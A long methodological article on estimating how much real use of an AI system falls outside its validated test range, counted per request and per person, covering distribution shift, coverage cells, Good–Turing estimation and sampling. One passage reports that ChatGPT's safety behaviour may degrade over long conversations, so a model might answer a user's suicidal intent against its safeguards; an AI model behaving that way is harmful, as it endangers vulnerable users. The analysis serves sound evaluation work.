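# Measuring how much real use of an AI system falls outside its tested range, weighted by the people affected

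## What is measured: inputs outside the tested range, counted by request and by person

Developers test an artificial-intelligence (AI) system before release on a limited set of inputs, such as photographs, patient records or typed questions. After release, other people supply the inputs, and some of these resemble nothing in the tests. Good test results are weak evidence of how the system will handle them. An analyst can estimate how much real use falls outside the tested range, and how many people it comes from, using usage records, a sample of real inputs and a description of what the tests covered.

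A system's validated range is the set of inputs on which testing has shown that it performs acceptably, by a stated standard. An out-of-range input is an input from real use that lies outside that set, whether or not the system handles it well. For example, if the makers of a translation app tested it only on printed text, handwriting is out of range even if the app reads it well, because nobody has shown that it does.

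No single standard metric appears to exist for the share of use outside the validated range, weighted by people or not, so anyone who wants the figure has to combine methods from several fields. Machine learning provides the theory of changing inputs and tools for detecting unusual ones, and survey statistics provides methods for sampling and reweighting. Epidemiology provides a detailed account of how an average over events differs from an average over groups of events.

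### Training, validation and deployment data

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, given here as they stood in May 2026. Training data are the examples developers use to fit the system's learnable parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and to tune the settings that training doesn't adjust. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation, which must confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service. Input data, also commonly called deployment data, are what the system receives in use and bases its output on.

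Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that "validation" in machine learning means the frequent checks a development team makes during training to calibrate the training algorithm. In software engineering, it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets the needs of its intended users. "Validated range" uses the software engineering sense, so the evidence for it comes from what the AI Act calls testing data. Scores on examples that the team also used for tuning are poor evidence because they tend to overstate the model's performance.

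Developers often assume that training, testing and real use draw on the same distribution, meaning that each kind of input, with its right answer, turns up about equally often in all three. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this by its usual name, the closed-world assumption, and review what engineers can do when it fails. Distribution shift is any difference between testing and real use in how often each kind of input turns up, or in which answer is right for a given input.

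### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for an input and y for its right answer. Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) how often each answer is the right one, and p(y|x) how likely the answer y is to be right once x is known. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit that checks machine-learning data, starts from the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which splits in two ways:

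p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x) = p(x|y) · p(y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between testing and use, while p(y|x) stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, includes a hospital merger in its checklist of such changes. When a city hospital buys a group of rural practices, its software receives records from patients with a different mix of ages and occupations. A given record still calls for the same diagnosis, but some kinds of records that used to be scarce are now more common.

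In label shift, the frequency of the answers, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a larger share of coughing patients have influenza in January than in July, though patients with influenza look much the same in either month. Software calibrated on summer patients will underestimate the probability of influenza in winter.

In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used Epic Systems model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* dates the pause to three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived there, and after nurses had reported too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues,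 one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the problem to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection might now be caused by COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts*, published later, states more cautiously that dataset shift could have caused the extra alerts. Finlayson and colleagues also mention changed patient demographics, so this standard example of concept shift probably involved some covariate shift too.

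The three kinds of shift often occur together, as DataEval's documentation warns. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that critics have found the assumption of pure covariate shift or pure label shift insufficient for common tasks of adapting a model to new data. The classification remains in use because it is convenient, and it appears in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models. The names vary more than the ideas do. Hodge and colleagues group label shift and concept shift together as "semantic" shifts, and they illustrate label shift with the appearance of a new class of object, whereas DataEval defines it as a change in the proportions of existing classes.

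A new class adds inputs that no test covered, but a change in the proportions of the old classes may not. A count of unfamiliar inputs will miss a pure concept shift, in which the same questions keep coming in but their right answers have changed. Such a shift can still make the original test evidence worthless.

### Shifted, out of range, or unlike the training data

The distribution of inputs can shift without any input falling outside the tested range, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Suppose a hospital tests an X-ray reader on young and old patients, finds it acceptable on both, and then admits many more old patients than before. The distribution has shifted, but the share of out-of-range inputs is zero because the tests covered every kind of image the reader receives. Average accuracy may still fall if the old patients' images are harder to read.

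*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for separating such causes. In one example, a model trained on data from West Virginia predicts from demographics whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method breaks down this drop in three steps, using a shared distribution that gives most weight to the sorts of people who are common in both states. The first step, from the training mix to the shared mix, measures how much of the drop comes from familiar hard cases becoming more frequent. The second keeps the shared mix but replaces West Virginia's relationship between demographics and employment with Maryland's, which measures the effect of that change. The third, from the shared mix to Maryland's own, measures the effect of poor performance on people who were rare or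 absent in training. The three terms add up to the whole drop. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the first and third terms is somewhat arbitrary. The method also uses the training data as its baseline, which may differ from the range that was tested.

An input can also be foreign to the job itself. Engineers of autonomous vehicles write down an operational design domain, the conditions for which they claim that the system is safe. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector built for the European market: a Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign, present in only a handful of training images, is inside the domain but the model may never have learned it. The validated range asks for more than a declared domain does, because it needs test results. If the rare sign was missing from the tests as well, it is out of range, however firmly the developers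 meant to cover it. (How an analyst draws the boundary in practice is a separate problem.)

Much of the technical literature measures how far inputs are from the training data, rather than from the tested range. In DataEval's toolkit, drift detection checks whether a whole batch of incoming data is consistent with the training data, while out-of-distribution detection scores how anomalous each input is. Of the two, only out-of-distribution detection can be used to count inputs, because a batch may pass the drift test even if it contains a few very strange cases.

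Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English chatbot prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. In samples of 1,000, they compared the prompts available for fine-tuning, the later round of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, with prompts from later months, other places and other groups of users. Their similarity measure, MAUVE, falls towards 0 as the shift grows. It averaged 0.54 between prompts separated by time and only 0.05 between prompts separated by geography. Prompts also differed between user groups, which the researchers formed by how early people started and how many prompts they sent per day. This is good evidence that a chatbot's input changes with its users, but the study doesn't give the share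 of prompts outside a tested range, because it used fine-tuning data for comparison.

An input's distance from the training data does not determine whether it is in the validated range. As Ashmore and colleagues describe, testers sometimes deliberately include cases that are absent from training. If the system passes, those inputs are in range even though they are unlike the training data. Inputs in a language the model trained on can resemble the training data and still be out of range, because nobody has tested the model's answers in that language.

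### Requests and people

Suppose N people use a system in a stated period, say a week. Person i sends nᵢ requests (at least one), of which kᵢ are out of range. There are three ways to express how much use is out of range.

- Request share = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N). This is out-of-range requests divided by all requests.
- Mean personal share = (k₁/n₁ + k₂/n₂ + … + k_N/n_N) / N. Each person's own fraction comes first, and the average over people second, so that everyone counts once.
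- Ever-affected share = (number of people with kᵢ ≥ 1) / N. This is the fraction of people with at least one out-of-range request in the period.

The person to count is sometimes someone other than the user. For a sepsis alert, it is the patient the system makes a decision about.

An invented example shows how far counts by request and by person can differ. A patient-information chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a week from 200,000 users. Most users ask one or two questions, but a small group uses it heavily.

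| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Requests per person per week | 2 | 32 | |
| Requests per week | 360,000 | 640,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fraction out of range | 10% | 2% | |
| Out-of-range requests | 36,000 | 12,800 | 48,800 |

The request share is 48,800 / 1,000,000 = 4.88%.

The mean personal share is (180,000 × 10% + 20,000 × 2%) / 200,000 = 18,400 / 200,000 = 9.2%.

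The 18,400 figure adds up each person's fraction of out-of-range requests, so it isn't a count of affected people. A light user with one out-of-range request out of two adds a half to it. The 10% is an average over people whose own fraction in a given week can only be 0, 50% or 100%.

Both percentages describe the same week. The heavy users are a tenth of the people but send 64% of the requests, so their low rate dominates the request share, while the light users' higher rate dominates the average over people. Epidemiologists face the same problem in trials that assign a treatment to whole hospitals or schools. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine a trial with three clusters of 10 participants, in which the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 participants, in which it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over participants and 3 over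 clusters. If each user is a cluster and each request a participant, the average over participants corresponds to the request share and the average over clusters to the mean personal share. The formula in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* likewise averages within each cluster first, then across clusters, with equal weight for each cluster regardless of size. An analyst who has only a table of requests can compute the mean personal share as a weighted average, giving each of person i's requests the weight 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of requests that person sent.

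The gap between the two shares has a simple form:

request share − mean personal share = cov(nᵢ, kᵢ/nᵢ) / n̄

Here n̄ is the mean number of requests per person, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who send more requests tend to have a higher out-of-range fraction and negative when they tend to have a lower one. If request count and out-of-range fraction are uncorrelated, the per-request and per-person shares are equal, even if some people send many more requests than others. Statisticians call cluster size informative when outcomes depend on it; here, the cluster size is the number of requests a person sends.

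Kahan and colleagues insist that the question should determine which average to use, and the same applies here. An operator who wants to know how many of tomorrow's answers will respond to inputs outside the tested range needs the request share. The mean personal share better reflects what the service is like for individual users, and it keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result.

The ever-affected share is never smaller than the mean personal share, because anyone with a fraction above zero counts in full. It can be larger or smaller than the request share. If one person sent all the out-of-range requests, for example, it could be tiny. For a fixed group of people, it never falls as the period lengthens, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the period. Computing it also requires knowing whether the out-of-range requests came from many people or a few, which the table doesn't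 show.

OpenAI has published figures by message and by user, though for sensitive topics rather than out-of-range inputs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in around 0.01% of messages but among around 0.07% of the users active in a given week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.03% and 0.15%. The company calls these initial estimates of rare events that are hard to detect. If both psychosis or mania figures are correct to the nearest hundredth of a percent, rounding alone means the ratio between them could be anywhere from about 4 to 15.

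Healthcare is a much more common subject, but its share of users is still much larger than its share of messages. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all messages are about healthcare, while one in four of over 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, sends a prompt about it each week.

Such comparisons work only when both figures count the same thing, and OpenAI's figures on suicide do not. The 0.15% of weekly users covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, so dividing one by the other gives a number with no clear meaning.

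## Define the range in which the system was validated

All three shares count out-of-range requests, so an analyst has to decide where the validated range ends before computing any of them. Developers can write down limits on the inputs, sort inputs into categories and check which categories the tests covered well enough, or measure how far a new input lies from the nearest test case. These methods can give very different ranges for the same system, as can different settings of one method.

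### Written limits

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff, since helicopters carry no sensor for it. The network takes in 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. Its operational design domain sets a minimum and maximum for each parameter. These limits can be tighter than what the sensors can record, because the engineers exclude regions where the data are thin or the model performs badly. A separate function marks the weight estimate as invalid if an input breaks any of the domain's rules.

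Limits like these are easy to read and check. A program can apply them to every input in the usage records, and two people who apply them will get the same count.

A range defined by limits on many parameters contains a lot of space with no test samples. Valot and colleagues test their model on 2,110 samples, more than the 1,811 they calculate they need to estimate its average error precisely. But splitting each of the 14 parameters at its midpoint divides the domain into 2¹⁴ = 16,384 parts, and at any one moment the samples can occupy at most 2,110 of them. Many of the empty parts will be combinations that no helicopter ever flies, but others may occur in real flights, though rarely, and the average error gives little information about those.

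*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader limit, the target application scope, which is the setting the developers built the system for. Its example is a component that recognizes stop signs and whose scope is public streets in Germany. A car leaves the scope when it crosses into France, which its GPS position will show. It also leaves the scope if Germany changes the design of its stop signs. In the example, use abroad makes up half of all out-of-scope use, so even a perfect GPS check would miss the other half. Kläs and colleagues warn that developers usually can't derive the probability of out-of-scope use from statistics alone. Developers have to combine earlier usage data with expert judgement, and the experts should err on the pessimistic side.

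### Cells with enough test cases

Sorting inputs into cells lets the analyst base the validated range on test evidence rather than on what the developers meant to cover. A cell is one combination of recorded features, such as a question that is in Spanish, about medication, and under 20 words long. The analyst counts the test cases in each cell and sets a support threshold, the minimum number a cell needs to count as tested. The validated range consists of the cells that reach this threshold and in which the system also performed acceptably.

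Without a threshold, a single test case can make a cell look covered. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to map 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks (standard test sets) onto a US government database of occupations and work activities. If one task is enough to cover a skill, the benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the skills in the database. But the tasks cluster around two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of US employment by the researchers' weighting. Management gets only 1.4% of the tasks, although 88% of management work is digital. Most of the tasks fall in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of the country's jobs.

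Employment figures don't measure how much people use agents for each kind of work, and programmers may well use them more than managers do. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust any coverage figure that gives every category equal weight.

### Distance from the test cases

Some inputs are hard to sort by their recorded features. Two chest X-rays can match on every recorded feature, and a model can still process them very differently. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers called a learned representation, and inputs that it processes similarly usually have representations that are close together. An analyst can call an input in range if its representation is within some distance r of the representation of at least one test case that the system handled acceptably.

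*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) draws a boundary in this kind of space as a range of values instead of a distance. An auditor sets a requirement, such as that a face classifier stays over 95% accurate while the face turns by up to a certain angle. The method then takes the number in the representation that corresponds to that angle and looks for the range over which the requirement provably holds. That range goes on a spec-sheet, and whoever deploys the model can convert a new image into the same numbers and check whether it falls inside.

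This works without anyone describing the input in words, which is an advantage with images. But the proof holds near individual training examples, while the range on the sheet averages over those examples, adds a margin and covers one number at a time. An image can therefore pass the check without being close to any example for which the proof holds.

Defining the range by distance has a similar weakness. Whether an input counts as inside the range depends on r and on the choice of network, and neither means much to an outsider. Distance scores are also commonly used to detect unusual inputs, which is a different task from defining the range. For a chatbot, a range made of cells inside written limits is easier to explain and debate.

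### Features that bound a language model's range

Language is the obvious first feature. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations in 95 languages, all shared publicly by users of five chatbots. People choose what to share, so the collection isn't a fair sample of use, but it shows that a developer who tests in ten languages leaves dozens outside the validated range.

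The task matters at least as much. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds a mismatch between common benchmarks and everyday work with language models, which often calls for open-ended reasoning and attention to context. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) measures such a mismatch by comparing about 6,000 climate questions that people asked chatbots with about 3,100 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, user intent and the form of answer it called for.

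Fact lookup made up as much as 60% of ClimaQA, roughly 40 percentage points more than its share of user requests. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. The share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 points higher in the benchmark than among users, and the benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition. Both of its subsets come from the same project, so these results describe ClimaQA more than climate benchmarks in general.

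Liu and colleagues also compared only the questions on atmospheric science, and the test questions still differed from users' questions in intent and answer form. An analyst who defined cells by topic alone would miss this difference and call the atmospheric science cell well tested.

Test queries can differ from real ones in length even when their averages are similar. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries from the logs of a Danish question-answering system with three sets of 1,000 synthetic ones. Real queries averaged 7.0 words, and synthetic queries written as keywords averaged 6.5. Yet 8.8% of the real queries were single words, compared with 0.2% of the keyword set and none in the other two sets. A tester who relied on the keyword set would have about two single-word queries to represent nearly a tenth of real queries.

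Many benchmarks leave out the number of turns in a conversation. *Prosa* (2026) describes a test set of 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, 51% of which have more than one user turn, and contrasts it with widely used benchmarks that have only one. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

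A good result on opening questions doesn't validate the system for the fiftieth turn of a conversation. OpenAI didn't say after how many turns the problem starts, and it said it was working on a fix, so a tester has to find the current model's limit by testing conversations of different lengths.

Tools change the system as well as the input. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model used in two clinical services. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone could not reveal the resulting difference in behaviour. The researchers also gave several models the same prompt, written to help users check answers.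 It raised one model's score for such help to the maximum and left another's unchanged.

Test results apply to the whole configuration that was tested, which includes the instructions, memory, searchable documents and tools. If an operator adds web search after the tests, requests that trigger a search belong in new cells, which start with no test cases.

### Estimating under-tested use before launch

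Before launch there is no real use to count, but developers may have test cases from the kind of use they expect, for instance from a small pilot. They can apply Good–Turing estimation to these cases to estimate how much future use will fall in thinly tested cells. According to Maurer's *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022), Alan Turing's team found the method while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and his co-worker I. J. Good later analysed it.

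Suppose n test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as future use. Let f_s be the number of cells that hold exactly s test cases, and let τ be the support threshold. We want to estimate the probability that the next real input falls in a cell with fewer than τ test cases.

Take one test case out of the set and pretend that it is the next real input. The other cases cover its cell fewer than τ times exactly when the cell held τ cases or fewer to begin with, since one of those was the case itself. Now do the same with every test case in turn. The f_s cells with s cases each contain s·f_s cases, so the share of test cases that land in an under-tested cell is

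under-tested share ≈ (1·f₁ + 2·f₂ + … + τ·f_τ) / n

The algebra confirms this. Write p_x for the probability of cell x. The expected probability that the next input falls in a cell seen exactly k times so far is the sum, over all cells, of

C(n, k) · p_x^(k+1) · (1 − p_x)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. That sum equals (k+1)/(n+1) times the expected number of cells that would be seen k+1 times in a sample of n+1. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give this identity and the step that makes it usable, which is to plug in the count from the n cases at hand and get (k+1)·f₍k₊₁₎/n. Adding up the results for k = 0 to τ − 1 gives the formula above.

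Here is an invented test set, separate from the chatbot example, with n = 1,000:

| Test cases in the cell (s) | Number of such cells (f_s) | Test cases they contain (s·f_s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 111 | 208 |

At a threshold of 5, the estimate is 208 / 1,000 = 20.8%.

A more obvious calculation takes each cell's observed frequency as its probability and adds up the cells with fewer than five cases. That gives (60 + 50 + 36 + 32) / 1,000 = 17.8%. The two methods always differ by the last term of the Good–Turing sum, τ·f_τ/n, which is 3.0 points here. At a threshold of 1, that term is the entire Good–Turing estimate, so the method puts 60 / 1,000 = 6.0% of future use in cells with no test cases. Using observed frequencies gives zero, because no test case fell into those cells.

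Observed frequencies assign all the probability to the cells that appeared in the sample. Lee and Böhme show that this overstates the probability of those cells, especially the rare ones. By their formula, if a cell with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 appears at all in 1,000 cases, its observed frequency averages about 1.6 in 1,000.

Good–Turing estimates have a slight upward bias because setting one case aside leaves only n − 1. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) notes that treating the cell counts as independent, a common simplification, makes this bias seem to vanish. At a threshold of 1, Maurer bounds the bias at 1/n, so with 1,000 cases it is at most 0.1 percentage points and hardly matters.

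Chance matters more, because the squared error can be large even on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that, at a threshold of 1, it can reach about 0.61/n for the least favourable distribution. With 1,000 cases, that means a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, which is large relative to an estimate of 6.0%. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's squared error, but this reduces the typical error by only about a tenth. Small unseen shares are especially hard to estimate in relative terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can do so accurately for every possible distribution, so some assumption about the rare cells is unavoidable.

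Maurer applies the same idea to distances. He counts the test cases that are farther than r from every other test case, instead of those that are alone in their cell. The share of such cases estimates the probability that the next input will be farther than r from all the test cases. His general guarantee is loose, though, allowing a typical error of up to √(7/n), or 8.4 percentage points for 1,000 cases.

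### Blind-spot mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies this method to machine learning. It defines blind-spot mass as the probability of landing in a cell (which it calls a state) with fewer collected examples than a threshold. The paper counts data that developers collected for training and calibration, but the definition works equally well for test cases.

They test the measure on two sets of readings from wearable motion sensors. A commercial partner's set has 1,674 short windows from 12 activities, and the part of PAMAP2, a public benchmark, that they use has 1,533 five-second windows from 14 activities. On PAMAP2 they divide the data into progressively finer cells. Activity alone gives 14 cells, adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The blind-spot mass rises each time. They then apply the measure to 275 hospital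 admissions from a demonstration version of the MIMIC-IV database, using the first four characters of the main diagnosis code as the cell.

In both the partner's data and the hospital admissions, 94.9% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that the problem is general.

There are several reasons to doubt that. Pal and colleagues attribute their figures to Good–Turing estimation in the abstract, but in the methods section they report using observed frequencies. This makes little difference to the headline figure, because Good–Turing could add at most 5.1 points to 94.9%. At a threshold of 1, however, their calculation would return zero for any dataset.

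The fineness of the cells has a much larger effect. PAMAP2 shows how large, because the number of states alone caps the result. The share below a threshold of 5 is highest when every state but one holds exactly four windows:

| PAMAP2 cells | States | Average windows per state | Highest possible share in states with fewer than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 110 | 3.4% |
| Activity and tilt | 44 | 35 | 11.2% |
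| Activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 20 | 20.1% |

None of these comes near 95%. The headline figure for wearables comes from the partner's data, which the researchers divided more finely for that one comparison. They need nearly 400 states to place 94.9% of the 1,674 windows in states that hold at most four windows each. In their worked breakdown of the same data, which uses activities alone as states, they set the threshold at 150 instead of 5.

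The hospital figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that fewer than five admissions shared. The other 14 admissions can belong to two codes at most. With so few patients and so many possible diagnoses, a figure of about that size was almost inevitable. Both datasets were small and very finely divided, so nearly everything in them fell into cells with few cases. It is probably a coincidence that their percentages agree to one decimal place.

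The PAMAP2 windows also aren't independent, as Good–Turing requires. They come from only two people, and each window starts two and a half seconds after the last, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. When a brief, rare movement appears in two overlapping windows, its cell holds two cases instead of one, which lowers f₁ and makes the unseen share look smaller than it is. We also can't learn much from two people about how a third walks, so for questions about new users the effective sample size is closer to 2 than to 1,533.

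The most important assumption is that the collected data come from the same distribution as real use. Developers can conveniently compute the measure before deployment, which Pal and colleagues present as a strength, but it only shows how much additional data of the same kind would fall in thin cells. If the Danish system's developers had applied it to their synthetic queries, they would have learned almost nothing about the single-word queries that made up 8.8% of real use.

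### Counting with a sample of real use

A separate sample of real inputs removes most of these difficulties. Once the test set is complete, the analyst knows how many test cases each cell holds. The analyst then draws real requests at random and sorts each into its cell. A request is out of range if its cell holds fewer test cases than the support threshold or if the system performed badly in that cell. The out-of-range share is the number of these requests divided by the number drawn.

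A cell with no test cases automatically counts as out of range, so unseen cells require no inference. This includes cells for requests in a language that nobody thought of.

For counting, it also no longer matters where the test cases came from. Experts can write them, or developers can deliberately add rare and difficult cases. This would invalidate a Good–Turing estimate, which needs test cases in their natural proportions, but here it only moves more cells above the threshold. The test cases in a cell still have to represent the real inputs in that cell. If they don't, the cell is too coarse, as with the climate questions that matched on topic and differed in everything else.

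A pilot with a few hundred real users can supply such a sample before the full launch, if those users resemble the ones who come later. Developers who have only one dataset can fall back on Good–Turing if they have good reason to think the data resembles future use.

### Choosing cells and threshold in advance

Merging two cells combines their test cases, which can lift a thinly tested cell above the threshold but can never push a well-tested one below it. An analyst who has seen the result can therefore merge cells until the out-of-range share looks acceptable, or split them until it looks alarming. Writing down the features, cut points and threshold before looking at the sample of real use prevents this.

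Features should be things that could plausibly affect the system's performance, and they must appear in both the test cases and the usage records. A hospital might want to include the patient's age, but it can't use age to define a cell if the chatbot's records don't contain it.

The threshold should follow from the standard that the system has to meet. If the system passes all s test cases in a cell, and the cases are independent and typical of the cell, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/s). Five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. It takes 29 straight passes to bring the limit below 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. A threshold of 5 is therefore very low for anything that gives medical information.

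Higher thresholds quickly increase the number of test cases needed. Four languages, ten topics, three lengths, short or long conversations, and tools on or off make 4 × 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 480 cells, and 59 cases in each would take 28,320 test cases. Few developers will have that many, so they need to decide beforehand which distinctions to give up first. For example, they might pool the three lengths wherever a cell has too few cases, but never pool languages. It also helps to choose one coarser and one finer set of cells at the start and report the share for every set. If the share moves from 5% to 40% between the coarse set and the fine one, readers should know that before relying on either figure.

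## Sample real use, and know how precise the sample is

Once the range is written down, the analyst needs real requests to compare with it. The analyst can draw requests at random from the usage records, or draw people at random and take every request they sent in the period. This choice determines which of the three shares the sample can estimate and how precisely.

### Drawing requests or drawing people

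If the analyst draws a random sample of 10,000 from the invented patient-information chatbot's 1,000,000 weekly requests, the fraction of the sample that is out of range directly estimates the request share and should be close to 4.88%.

The draw over-represents heavy users, though. A light user, who sends 2 requests, has about a 2% chance of appearing in it, while a heavy user, who sends 32, has a 27.5% chance. About 61% of the people in the sample will be heavy users, compared with 10% of the people who use the chatbot.

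A 1% random sample of requests can't measure the ever-affected share, meaning the share of users who sent at least one out-of-range request. When a light user with two requests appears in the sample, it nearly always contains only one of them, and the other may have been the one out of range. If a heavy user sent 32 requests and only one was out of range, the sample has a 1% chance of including it.

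Sampling users solves this. A random 2,000 users will have sent about 10,000 requests in total, so the labelling work is about the same. The analyst knows nᵢ and kᵢ for everyone in the sample and can compute all three shares from their definitions.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used both designs on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day, and separately took all 812,650 conversations of 11,905 people. In the daily samples, the number of user messages per conversation and the complexity of those messages both grew about 1.5-fold. Individual users changed much less, and moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time. Most of the growth came from new users who arrived with different habits. An analyst with only the daily samples could easily have concluded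 that people were learning to use the chatbot in more complex ways.

Neither of these samples can be averaged without weighting. If the same number of conversations is drawn every day, each conversation on a busy day has a lower chance of selection. For the sample of people, Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more. This design deliberately over-represents frequent users. To estimate a share for all users, an analyst has to weight each person by one divided by their chance of selection.

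### The mean personal share from a sample of requests

Some analysts will only have a sample of requests. They can still estimate the mean personal share if they know how many requests each sender made in the whole period. Let yⱼ be 1 if sampled request j is out of range and 0 if it isn't, and let n₍ⱼ₎ be the number of requests that its sender made. The estimator divides one weighted sum by another:

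mean personal share ≈ Σⱼ (yⱼ / n₍ⱼ₎) / Σⱼ (1 / n₍ⱼ₎)

Weighting each of person i's nᵢ requests by 1/nᵢ makes everyone count equally, however much they use the system. If the period has M requests in total, each draw picks any given request with probability 1/M, so person i adds nᵢ × (1/M) × (1/nᵢ) = 1/M to the expected weight of a draw. Over N people, the expected weight is N/M.

Only the kᵢ out-of-range requests count in the numerator, so person i adds kᵢ/(nᵢM) to it. Dividing the total numerator by the total denominator gives (k₁/n₁ + … + k_N/n_N) / N, which is the mean personal share. A ratio of two random sums is slightly biased, but the bias is negligible with thousands of requests.

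In the chatbot example, a typical draw of 10,000 requests looks like this:

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests drawn | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 |
| Out of range | 360 | 128 | 488 |
| Weight per request | 1/2 | 1/32 | |
| Sum of weights | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Weighted out-of-range requests | 180 | 4 | 184 |

The unweighted share is 488 / 10,000 = 4.88%, and the weighted share is 184 / 2,000 = 9.2%. Both match the shares in the full records.

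The count of each sender's requests has to come from the full records. If the analyst instead weights each request by one over the number of times its sender appears in the sample, the result is about 5.2%, which is an average over the people who happened to be sampled, most of whom are heavy users. The analyst doesn't need to know who anyone is, because the operator can attach the number 2 or 32 to each request and withhold the identifier.

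### Who is missing from the records

The sampling frame is the list from which an analyst draws a sample. For a deployed AI system, it is usually a log of requests or a table of accounts, and neither matches the user population exactly.

The number of accounts can differ from the number of people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) expect their count of ChatGPT accounts to exceed the number of users, because one person can register several email addresses. The count relies on browser cookies for people who aren't logged in, so anyone who clears their cookies or uses a second device is counted as a new user. Shared accounts cause the opposite error. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe accounts that were reselling access to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, so one account could stand for many customers. They also found networks of automated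 accounts producing spam, where many accounts presumably stood for very few people.

Splitting one person into several or merging several into one doesn't change the request share. Splitting pulls the mean personal share towards the request share, because a heavy user who appears as several people counts several times. If every heavy user of the example chatbot appeared as four people with 8 requests each, the mean personal share would fall from 9.2% to 7.5%. Merging raises the ever-affected share if each merged account counts as one person and only some of its users were affected. For example, a family of five with one out-of-range request between them would count as a single affected user.

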